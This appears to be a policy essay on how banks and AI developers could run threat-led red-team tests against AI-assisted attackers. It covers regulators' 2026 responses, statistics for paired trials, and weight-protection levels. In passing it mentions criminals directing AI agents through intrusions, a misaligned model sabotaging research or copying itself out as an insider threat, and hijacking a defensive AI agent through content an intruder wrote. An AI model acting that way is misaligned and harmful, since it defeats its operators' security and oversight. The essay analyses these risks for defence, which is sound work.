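| Actor | Criminals who steal data and extort the owners; a few people set goals for AI agents | Documented |
| Evidence | Anthropic's September 2026 account of the group's intrusions | One company's account of what AI did |
| Target and flag | The cloud system with customers' records; the flag is a planted set of fictitious records | Inferred from the group's earlier thefts |
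| Techniques | Use of a stolen token, exploration of the cloud system, wider permissions, copying of data | Documented |
| Tempo | Three hours from first use of the token to full control; later, as fast as the agent can work | Documented for one victim, then a forecast |
| Permitted tools | In the first run, several agents on a commercial model below the top tier; in the second, the strongest model available to approved testers | Documented, then a forecast |
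| Computing budget | Up to 1 billion tokens per run | Assumption: about $850 at AISI's price for Opus 4.6 |
| Leg-up | If the testers have no token after two weeks, the bank issues one from an ordinary developer's account | Replaces a search that testers may not copy |
| Success criteria | Testers control the system and copy the planted records; defenders cancel the token before that happens | Set for this test |

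The testers need the leg-up because one affiliate searched 1.8 million Android apps for credentials, and a red team has no permission to collect and use other companies' passwords. The bank therefore hands over what such a search might have produced. The testers still have to turn an ordinary developer's token into control of the system. The second run should start from a different account and happen some weeks later, since the defenders may have learned from the first.

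Recording times makes the result more useful than recording only whether the agent reached the flag. Suppose an alarm sounds 50 minutes into the first run, and staff need another 80 minutes to investigate it and cancel the token. They finish at minute 130, 30 minutes before the agent would have gained control. In the second run, the stronger agent sets off an alarm after 20 minutes and gains control after 65. The staff again need 80 minutes, so they finish at minute 100, which is 35 minutes too late.

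If the bank had done only the first run and recorded only the outcome, it would have concluded that it could stop this group. The 80-minute figure is more useful because it measures the bank's own response, which the bank can later compare with the speed of any faster attacker without waiting for another test. The comparison is approximate, because a different agent may trigger different alarms.

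The bank can keep both runs in an ordinary scenario, although the second may look speculative. Ordinary scenarios should not rely on historical data alone. The ECB expects the provider to forecast where its chosen attackers will go next, and giving a documented group a better model is a modest forecast. Only one of the selected scenarios may be what TIBER-EU calls a "scenario-X", which does not have to copy a known threat. The European Commission allows it to rest on a "forward-looking and potentially fictive threat". The bank can save its scenario-X for something nobody has observed, such as a group whose agents discover a new flaw in the bank's database software during the attack.

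### What the authorities did in 2026

On 7 July 2026 three European bodies published documents on AI and cyberattacks. The ESRB had adopted its warning on 25 June.

| Document | Force | Main request | Red-team tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated Regulation 2025/1190 | Binding law | Threat-led tests of important financial firms | Its whole subject, with no rule on testers' use of AI |
| ESRB warning | Advice | Authorities and firms should prepare for AI-enabled attacks | Names TIBER and threat-led penetration testing in a footnote |
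| ECB letter | Supervisor's request with a deadline | An action plan from each large bank by 31 October | Not mentioned |
| Commission action plan | Policy plan that creates no duties for banks | Better access to AI, faster repairs, European AI development | Not mentioned, apart from one reference to automated penetration testing |

The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) comes closest to addressing AI in red-team tests. It asks authorities to consider closer cooperation alongside the existing testing frameworks, which it lists in a footnote. The ESRB also says it will consider whether testing frameworks and future scenarios need to reflect the new threat, but it gives no date.

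The ECB's letter carries more weight with banks because it comes from their supervisor. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), went to the chief executives of the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. It relies on duties that banks already have under DORA rather than creating new law, and supervisory teams will follow up on each plan. Its short-term priorities are faster repair of vulnerabilities, better monitoring and checks on suppliers. Buch also wants banks to deal with open findings from earlier inspections without delay. To free staff for this work, the ECB postponed an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027.

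An annex to the letter suggests exercises with "high-speed, high-volume attack scenarios". These could test the assumption about speed that tends to be wrong in ordinary red-team tests. But an exercise can also be a discussion in which managers only talk through an imagined attack. A bank could follow the suggestion that way and still not know whether its staff would need 80 minutes or eight hours to cancel a stolen token.

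Buch's priorities are still defensible, because British regulators found mostly basic failings in their CBEST tests. The letter is less useful to banks that have already fixed the basics and need to know what would happen next.

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) hardly mentions testing defences but could affect which AI tools testers can use. By the end of 2026, the Commission plans to publish a blueprint for how AI companies can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The blueprint will suggest criteria for different kinds of applicant, including security companies, but will not oblige AI companies to give anyone access. It will also set out what to do if a supplier or a foreign government withdraws access.

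An earlier suspension prompted the provision for withdrawn access. The ESRB reports that Anthropic suspended access to its latest models, citing US export controls. Anthropic has since reopened access under its current programme. A bank can prepare for another suspension by naming a second model in the test plan and arranging leg-ups for the stages where a weaker model would probably get stuck.

Unequal access also makes tests harder to compare across the EU. Authorities in one member state can recognise tests supervised by another. If testers in only one of the two countries have a frontier model, both tests may meet the same requirements on length, scenarios and experience while simulating very different attackers. An authority that relies on another country's test therefore has a practical reason to ask which model the testers used. The ESRB warns that limiting access to certain institutions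 or countries would fragment the single market in finance.

In Britain, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement in May. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes their view that frontier models are "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at higher speed and lower cost. They advised firms to plan for the risks and reduce them, but did not introduce a new requirement. The trade body UK Finance has reported that the Bank is considering AI scenarios for the regulated tests, though this, like the ESRB's undertaking, does not yet bind anyone.

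The British statement raises a problem for rules that measure a red team by its members' years of experience. If a model can outperform a skilled practitioner, five years of practice no longer guarantees that a tester can match an attacker who has the model. Experience still helps testers keep a test safe and recognise a promising lead, so it would be sensible to keep the experience requirement and add one on tools.

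Supervisors could push for AI-enabled attackers under the current rules. The authority approves the intelligence report only if the report ensures an effective test, so a test manager can ask why the attacker in a scenario has no AI and send the report back if the provider has no good answer. The manager can ask the same about the testers' tools when the test plan arrives. This could begin with the next report, but it would work test by test and depend on the manager's knowledge.

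### How old is the evidence?

A threat-led test copies attacks that somebody has already detected, investigated and described. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity from as early as December 2025. If a provider started its research for a bank in October 2026, the testers would finish the attack 18 to 21 weeks later, in February 2027, when the oldest intrusions in the report would be fourteen months old. If the bank were next tested three years later, the bank would still be relying in early 2030 on a test modelled on attackers from 2025.

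AISI estimates that models' time horizon on cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months, so it roughly doubles between the start of a test's research and the end of its attack. The 36 months between tests matter much more. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, anyone will be able to download the equivalent of today's best model for 29 to 32 of those months. Better threat intelligence cannot make today's test cover attacks that use such models, because those attacks have not happened yet.

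There are still good reasons to require evidence. A bank can run only a few scenarios, and the ECB wants those to be realistic rather than cover everything that is theoretically possible. Evidence also lets testers justify what they do to live payment systems. It protects banks from suppliers selling frightening scenarios, and the authority from banks that would rather face an exotic attack they expect to stop than a common one they don't.

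The ESRB's hypothetical scenarios show how speculation can lack the detail needed for a test. The ESRB offers them only to support discussion and doesn't estimate how likely they are. In the mildest one, criminals and state-affiliated groups use frontier models to steal from smaller banks and crypto-asset companies. The crypto companies lose the most, and some go bankrupt. The scenario specifies the actors, a motive and a type of target, but no techniques or attack path. Testers would have to invent those, and their choices would largely determine the result.

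Measurements of AI models let a provider write scenarios that go beyond past attacks without relying on guesswork. The provider can take the attacker's motive, targets and habits from documented intrusions, and the attacker's abilities from tests of existing models. For example, the ShinyHunters affiliates have a record of stealing data for extortion, and GPT-6 Astra completed AISI's hardest simulated network attack in all eleven of its finished runs. AISI's figures on open-weight models can help estimate when criminals might get a comparable model. A scenario that gives these criminals such a model is a forecast, but a supervisor can check the evidence for each part.

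The weakest part is generalizing from a simulated network without defenders to a real one. This matters less for a red-team test than for a written risk assessment, because the test includes the bank's defenders and measures how they respond.

Providers could also give each assumption a review date. The scenario above assumes that criminals do not yet have the strongest closed models. If an open-weight model completed AISI's hardest range next spring, that assumption would be out of date. The bank could then rerun only this scenario, without starting a new fifteen-month procedure. The full test, with fresh intelligence and defenders who do not expect it, would still follow the normal cycle.

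### What AI developers could borrow

For AI developers, the most valuable feature of these schemes is probably that outsiders approve the simulated attacker. A developer that hires its own red team can choose a weak attacker, give the team little time and announce that nobody reached the model weights. Under the EU's rules, an outside provider describes the attacker, the provider's staff work separately from the testers, and a public authority has to accept both the description and the test plan. A developer could copy much of this voluntarily by letting a government body such as AISI approve its scenarios.

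The EU's requirement that tests cover confidentiality, integrity and availability would also improve AI developers' tests. In a confidentiality scenario, an intruder would steal weights or training methods. In an integrity scenario, the intruder would secretly change training data or the model itself, and in an availability scenario, they would destroy a training run. RAND's security levels leave out sabotage, but a rule like the EU's would cover it.

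Planned leg-ups would carry over easily to tests of AI developers. If the plan sets a date for giving testers a researcher's account, they can't spend the entire engagement trying to break in, and the developer can't withhold the account because the test has become uncomfortable. The joint replay would also help, provided the developer first records how its staff behaved when they didn't know about the attack.

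Other parts of these schemes need changing for AI developers, such as the limit of one forward-looking scenario in three. Banks have been targets for decades, so intelligence providers have many cases to draw on. The public record of attacks on AI developers is short. It includes one criminal's search for an unreleased Claude model, but no detailed account of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. Under the limit, most of a developer's scenarios would have to be based on this record. Allowing two forward-looking scenarios in three might suit developers better, as long as the testers base the attacker's abilities on measurements.

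The timetable is also too slow. By AISI's faster estimate, models' time horizon would grow about ninefold during a fifteen-month procedure. A developer could keep the twelve weeks of attack but reuse its contracts, scope and control team, so that each new test began with the intelligence report. Under the EU's time limits for the remaining stages, each test would then take about nine months, or less if the two sides wrote their reports faster.

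Developers also have no equivalent of the banks' test managers. The European Commission plans an EU capacity for evaluating AI models from 2027. It is meant to assess what models can do and how well developers limit the risks, but the plan does not include attacks on the networks where developers keep their weights. An authority that took on this work would need people who can judge an attack plan and keep it secret from competitors and foreign states. Even if all twelve companies with published safety frameworks were tested at the same time, with two managers each, the authority would need only 24 test managers.

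## How should results change the protection that is required?

If a red team reaches a developer's model weights, the developer should close the path the team used, whatever tools the team had. A body supervising these tests would find it harder to judge whether other developers now need stronger protection, because a team that succeeds with AI might also have succeeded without it.

### Comparing teams with and without AI

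In a paired test, comparable teams attack the same systems with and without AI, and the difference between their results is an estimate of how much AI helps. The trial by Aguirre and colleagues had a similar design but studied lower-skilled attackers on predefined challenges. A developer would want to test professional teams on its own network or a faithful copy of it.

Both teams need the same starting access, time limit, goal and rules. They must not share findings, and each should face a different shift of defenders. The developer must not repair anything until both teams have finished.

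The organiser should decide at random which team gets AI. Otherwise the stronger teams may be the ones that choose it, as Pogorelec reports happened in Hack The Box's 2026 contest. The teams should also be about equally skilled, because AI helps some teams more than others. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes large gains for experienced teams in an earlier contest and weaker results for less-skilled ones.

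A comparison that starts out fair can become unfair during the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in the group without AI may use it anyway, that findings may spread between groups, and that a model may change partway through. The organiser therefore has to monitor which tools both teams use and keep the model version constant. The rules also need to define "without AI", because many search engines and code editors now include AI.

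A team will know whether it has AI, and people who expect AI to help may work harder when they have it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomised study whose five participants were all co-authors of the paper. They published detailed logs of their work so that others could check for bias. A red-team organiser could also publish such logs, pay both teams the same bonus for reaching the goal, and hide from the defenders which team has AI.

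If one team uses AI and another doesn't, the better team may win for reasons unrelated to AI. It helps to have the teams swap tools halfway through. For example, if a developer has two similar research clusters, each team could attack one with AI and the other without.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 4 days with AI | 30 days without |
| Team B | 25 days without | 7.5 days with AI |

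AI appears to make attackers 6.3 times as fast on cluster 1 (25/4) but only 4 times as fast on cluster 2 (30/7.5), because Team A is the better team. Using all four times gives a multiplier of

*M* = √((30 × 25) / (4 × 7.5)) = 5.

Each team and each cluster appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so differences in team skill and cluster difficulty cancel out. This assumes that AI speeds up both teams equally, and that neither team learns anything on its first cluster that helps on its second.

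Luck can still affect the results, and only testing more teams can reduce its influence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, meaning that chance alone would produce such a strong result at most once in 200 trials. If AI made no difference, the probability that every team with AI would finish before every team without it would be 1 in 20 with three teams on each side, 1 in 70 with four and 1 in 252 with five. Even this result would therefore need ten teams to meet the threshold. Ten ten-week tests, at $96,000 in labour each, could cost nearly $1 million.

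Few developers would pay that much to learn something that would help all of them. A public body could run the large trial once on a realistic copy of a developer's network and publish the multiplier. Each developer could then do a small paired test to see whether its own network is very different.

### From attack times to a required response time

Suppose a paired test gives the results below, with all times measured from the moment the team gets into the network.

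| Attackers | Time to reach the weights | Time defenders need to detect and stop them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 days | 8 days | Defenders stop them with 22 days to spare |
| With AI | 6 days | 8 days | Attackers reach the weights 2 days too early |

The same defence passes the unassisted test and fails the AI-assisted one. A developer that had run only the unassisted test would have thought its staff were almost four times as fast as they needed to be. The paired test shows that they need to detect and contain an intruder in under six days, less a margin.

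The margin is necessary because both times vary. Another team with the same AI might need only five days, and defenders who average five days will sometimes take eight. With a margin of one third, the limit is four days. The developer could require its staff to meet this limit in at least nine of every ten exercises, because their average could be within the limit even if some responses were too slow.

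The time limit for containing an intruder should start when the intruder gets in, not at the first alarm. Otherwise, a company that notices nothing for a week and then reacts within an hour would pass. "Contain" should mean that the intruder can no longer reach the weights, which may take longer than disconnecting one machine.

The developer could also make the attack slower. If it removed a shortcut and the assisted team then needed 15 days, the eight-day response would be fast enough. Only a new test with AI can confirm the slowdown, because an obstacle that delays people by two weeks might delay an agent by an hour.

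### What repeated attempts can prove

A red-team exercise is usually a single attempt, and an attacker's luck varies. Claude Mythos Preview's newer checkpoint completed AISI's simulated company attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but the underlying success rate could be well above or below 60 per cent. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If a share *p* of *n* attempts succeeds, the 95 per cent interval is

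(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Six successes in ten give a range of about 31 to 83 per cent. The earlier checkpoint's three in ten give about 11 to 60 per cent, so the two ranges overlap widely.

Developers hope for no successes at all, and for that case the calculation is simpler. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result still leaves plausible:

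*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Failed attempts, with no success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

One failed attempt rules out almost nothing, though the testers' account of where they got stuck may still be informative. Even ten failures don't rule out a true success rate of 26 per cent, and at that rate five real attacks would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one success.

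The number of test attempts a developer needs depends on how many attacks it expects. If all *n* test attempts fail, the highest plausible chance that at least one of *k* attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*), at 95 per cent confidence. To keep this below 10 per cent, *n* must be at least about 28.4 times *k*. A developer that expects two serious attacks before its next test would need 57 failed attempts.

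Sixty ten-week exercises by human teams would cost nearly $6 million in labour, which no client could pay. Agents make repetition affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range cost $168, so 60 runs would cost about $10,000. On a real network, the cheaper version of Lin and colleagues' agent cost $18 an hour, so 60 ten-hour runs would cost $10,800. Most of these attempts belong on a staging copy, because 60 attacks on the live network would exhaust the defenders and teach them what to expect.

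However, attempts by one model are not fully independent. If a model handles graphical interfaces badly, as the Stanford agent did, it may miss the same path 60 times. A rule of thumb from survey statistics gives the number of independent attempts that *n* similar ones are worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between attempts, from 0 for none to 1 for identical outcomes. If *r* is only 0.1, 60 attempts by one model are worth about nine independent ones, and the highest plausible success rate rises from 5 to 29 per cent. If six unrelated models make ten attempts each, the 60 attempts are worth about 32, and the rate is about 9 per cent. The correlation of 0.1 is invented, and models from different makers may share some weaknesses. Still, a developer with money for 60 runs should divide them among several models, harnesses and starting accounts.

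### Three ways to change the requirement

If the evidence holds up and AI makes attackers about five times as fast, regulators who rely on RAND's attacker classes and security levels could respond in three ways.

Test results could move an AI-assisted group into a higher attacker class. RAND's wording allows this, because two professionals whose output AI multiplies by 5 do as much work as the ten professionals in its definition of OC3. RAND also says the definition overrides the class's title, so the two need not be a "cybercrime syndicate".

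This could change a developer's plans considerably. When Nevo wrote his essay, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. If the lone professionals whom SL2 is meant to stop can now mount OC3 operations, the plan no longer protects against them.

But the two professionals match OC3 only at tasks that AI speeds up. AI doesn't give them a million dollars or an employee's access, and it may not make them any better at bribing people. Moving them up a class could lead a developer to spend money on threats they don't pose. The approach also fails at the top of the scale, because there is no class above OC5.

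Alternatively, regulators could keep the levels and strengthen the controls each level requires. RAND expected its lists of measures to need corrections over time, and new feasibility scores would show where they are needed. For example, if AI raises an attack's score for OC2 from 1 to 2, the countermeasure moves from SL3 to SL2. The first scores to recheck are those for the eight types of attack that RAND considered feasible only for OC4 or OC5.

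The existing scores are out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published theirs in 2026, but held their expert workshop in May 2025, almost a year before any model completed AISI's simulated company attack. If regulators revise the lists, they should date each edition. Otherwise, a company that met the 2024 list and a competitor that met a much stricter one could both call themselves SL3.

The third option is to require that a compromise take at least a set amount of money and time. For example, a developer might have to show that a team with the strongest available model, $1 million and a researcher's account cannot reach the weights before staff contain the attack. Testers can check this directly, and the developer may choose any defences that work.

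Cost is the less reliable half of such a requirement. RAND warns that the full cost of an attack is a misleading measure for state attackers, because they develop tools once and use them many times. A $500,000 browser exploit used in 50 operations adds only $10,000 to the cost of each. AI prices also fall quickly, and criminals may use stolen API keys instead of paying.

| Response | What it would mean after the paired test | Main weakness |
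|---|---|---|
| Move the AI-assisted group up a class | A developer worried about small skilled groups adopts SL3 | AI raises some of the group's abilities and not others |
| Keep the levels and strengthen the controls | The list for each affected level gains faster detection or stronger barriers | Experts have to revise the lists regularly |
| Require a cost and time to compromise | Staff must contain an AI-assisted team within four days | No test can reproduce the largest state operations |

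Stronger controls are the best basis for a general rule. Auditors can check them, developers can plan for them, and they cover threats such as bribery that a red team cannot fully test. A required response time is a useful addition because it shows whether the controls work together. Moving attacker groups between classes is most useful earlier, when a developer decides which ones to take seriously.

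None of the main documents on the higher levels settles this question. RAND's 2024 definitions don't mention attackers' AI. Nevo expects AI to strengthen weaker attackers, but he proposes developing the tools for SL5 rather than redefining the levels.

### Limits that do not depend on the attacker's speed

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for the top level. It is a first draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

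The draft uses RAND's OC5 category to define its attacker and leaves out what AI would add to that attacker's capabilities. It treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems, but it does not yet include measures specific to that threat.

Even so, its main defence would hold up well against faster attackers. The weights stay in isolated enclaves on a network with no outside connections, and hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, as in RAND's SL4 benchmark. The aim is to make theft take too long even if nobody notices it. The time a thief needs is

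time = size of the weights / permitted rate.

If stealing two terabytes of weights must take at least ten years, the limit would be about 6.3 kilobytes per second. But AI could help a thief compress the weights. If a quarter of the data were enough for a useful model, the theft would take two and a half years. The developer should therefore base the limit on the smallest version worth stealing. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet chosen a rate, and they acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that must leave.

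The same limit would not protect training methods. At 6.3 kilobytes per second, an attacker could copy out two megabytes of code, or roughly 50,000 lines, in about five minutes. Developers still need to detect theft of small secrets quickly, so the paired test remains relevant even if the weights are safe.

The draft requires organisations to test whether data can get out but lets each one choose how often. A company could comply by testing once every few years.

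### Expiry dates and retest triggers

A test result should have an expiry date, because attackers keep getting faster. The safety margin determines how long it can last. Suppose an assisted team needs *T* days to reach the weights, defenders need *D* days to stop it, and new models halve the attackers' time every *h* months. The defence remains fast enough for

*h* × log₂(*T*/*D*) months.

If *T* is six days, *D* is four days and *h* is 12 months, the result lasts about seven months. If the defenders need three days instead of four, it lasts a year, and each further halving of their time adds another year. Nobody has measured *h* for real intrusions, and AISI's time horizons can't be used instead because they don't measure speed.

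Conclusions about AI have gone out of date in less than seven months. Aguirre and colleagues finished a trial in January 2026 that found no significant benefit from AI, but by April, according to RAND, agents had made that finding outdated.

Certain events should trigger a retest before the scheduled date, because a much stronger model could appear the week after a test.

| Event | What it puts in doubt | What to repeat |
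|---|---|---|
| A new model completes a standard range in half the time of the model used in the test | The attack time and the success rate | Automated attempts on the staging copy |
| An open-weight model matches the one used in the test | The assumption that criminals lack such a model | The scenario with a criminal attacker |
| The developer gives an internal AI assistant wider access | The known attack paths | A test from an ordinary employee's account |
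| Investigators describe a new method of attack | The scenario | That scenario only |
| The developer starts to store a more dangerous model | The level of protection | A full red-team exercise |
| The expiry date passes | All of the above | A full red-team exercise |

A model's measured results, rather than its name, should determine when it must be retested. A rule that required a retest only for a new product would have missed the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which kept the same name but gave AISI stronger results.

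In other areas, security staff already repeat checks both on a schedule and when certain events occur. Under the SL5 draft, a company repeats employees' background checks every 13 to 18 months, and sooner if they move to a more sensitive job or monitoring raises concerns. The company also records which version of a detector screened each batch of incoming data, so that it can rescan the data when detectors improve. A developer could similarly record which model last attacked each of its defences.

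For strategically important AI systems, Nevo proposes quarterly exercises led by US intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command. The teams would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials, and the developer would have to fix critical findings quickly. The cycle for European banks, by comparison, is three years. Most developers could not arrange such exercises themselves, but they could run cheap automated attempts after each trigger and a full secret exercise once a year.

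Some protections take so long to build that a developer can't wait for a failed test before starting. Thiergart and colleagues point out that chip makers need years to add security features, and that companies have to request them before the design is final. A developer can quickly change staffing, access rights and response times in response to test results, but it has to base decisions about buildings and chips on forecasts of what attackers will be able to do when the work is finished.

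### The risk of overreacting

Critics might object that one dramatic result could lead regulators to adopt expensive rules. An agent that steals a dummy weights file overnight would make headlines, even if it failed in the next nine attempts. Developers might then spend heavily on defending against that one method and neglect others.

The recent jump in models' hacking ability may also have been less sudden than it looked. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) argues that the newest models followed a long trend. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would reach 87 per cent a year later. The leading models scored about 80 per cent at the start of 2026, and Mythos then scored 93. However, Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, which is supported by large AI developers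 that benefit if lawmakers stay calm. AISI's results on cyber tasks are also evidence against his argument, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend in those results.

Even if Meserole is right, a predictable rise would still make a fixed requirement inadequate. His argument is a good reason to write expiry dates and planned increases into the rules, so that regulators don't have to improvise after each surprising result.

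The more expensive and difficult to reverse a change is, the more evidence it should require. One successful attack is enough reason to close the path it used. One unusually fast attack can justify temporary measures, such as fewer accounts with access to the weights or more staff on duty at night. A permanent rule for the whole industry should wait until other teams have reproduced the result, and with other models. Slow projects are an exception, because waiting for certainty could delay them by years. A developer can start designing a secure facility on weaker evidence and postpone the decision to build it, which commits most of the money.

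### Defenders have AI too

A paired test in which only the attackers have AI would overstate the danger. Meserole describes how agents can sort through large numbers of alerts, find suspicious patterns and write new detection rules. If the defenders normally use such tools, they should use them during the test.

They don't have to gain as much from AI as the attackers do. Without AI on either side, the attackers in the example need 30 days and the defenders 8. If *M*ₐ is the attackers' multiplier and *M*_d the defenders', the defenders win as long as

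30/*M*ₐ > 8/*M*_d, or *M*ₐ/*M*_d < 3.75.

The defenders need to become only a third faster against attackers who are five times as fast, but they need to double their speed to meet the four-day limit.

Whether AI can do that depends on what causes the delay. Suppose that, of the eight days, five pass before anyone looks at the alert, the investigation takes one, and getting permission to disconnect research machines takes two. An agent that examines every alert immediately could remove most of the first six days, putting the defenders well within the limit. An agent that only speeds up the investigation would save at most a day, and the defenders would still be too late. An agent can't shorten the wait for permission unless managers agree in advance on what staff may disconnect.

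Nevo expects defenders to adopt AI more slowly than attackers, because they have to evaluate a tool, get it approved and coordinate its use on critical systems. Adoption can still be quick. By his figures, the share of companies with AI-powered systems for managing their security rose from 17 per cent in May 2023 to 55 per cent in August 2024. But owning such a system doesn't prove that a company responds faster. Under a requirement based on response time, a company gets credit for AI only if it makes the defenders faster, whereas under a list of controls it might get credit just for buying the system.

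Defensive AI also gives attackers a new target. Meserole warns about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that investigates intrusions could easily have all three, since it reads internal records along with files and messages that the intruder may have written. An intruder who took control of it could suppress alerts or send data out through a trusted channel. The red team should therefore also have permission to attack the defenders' AI.
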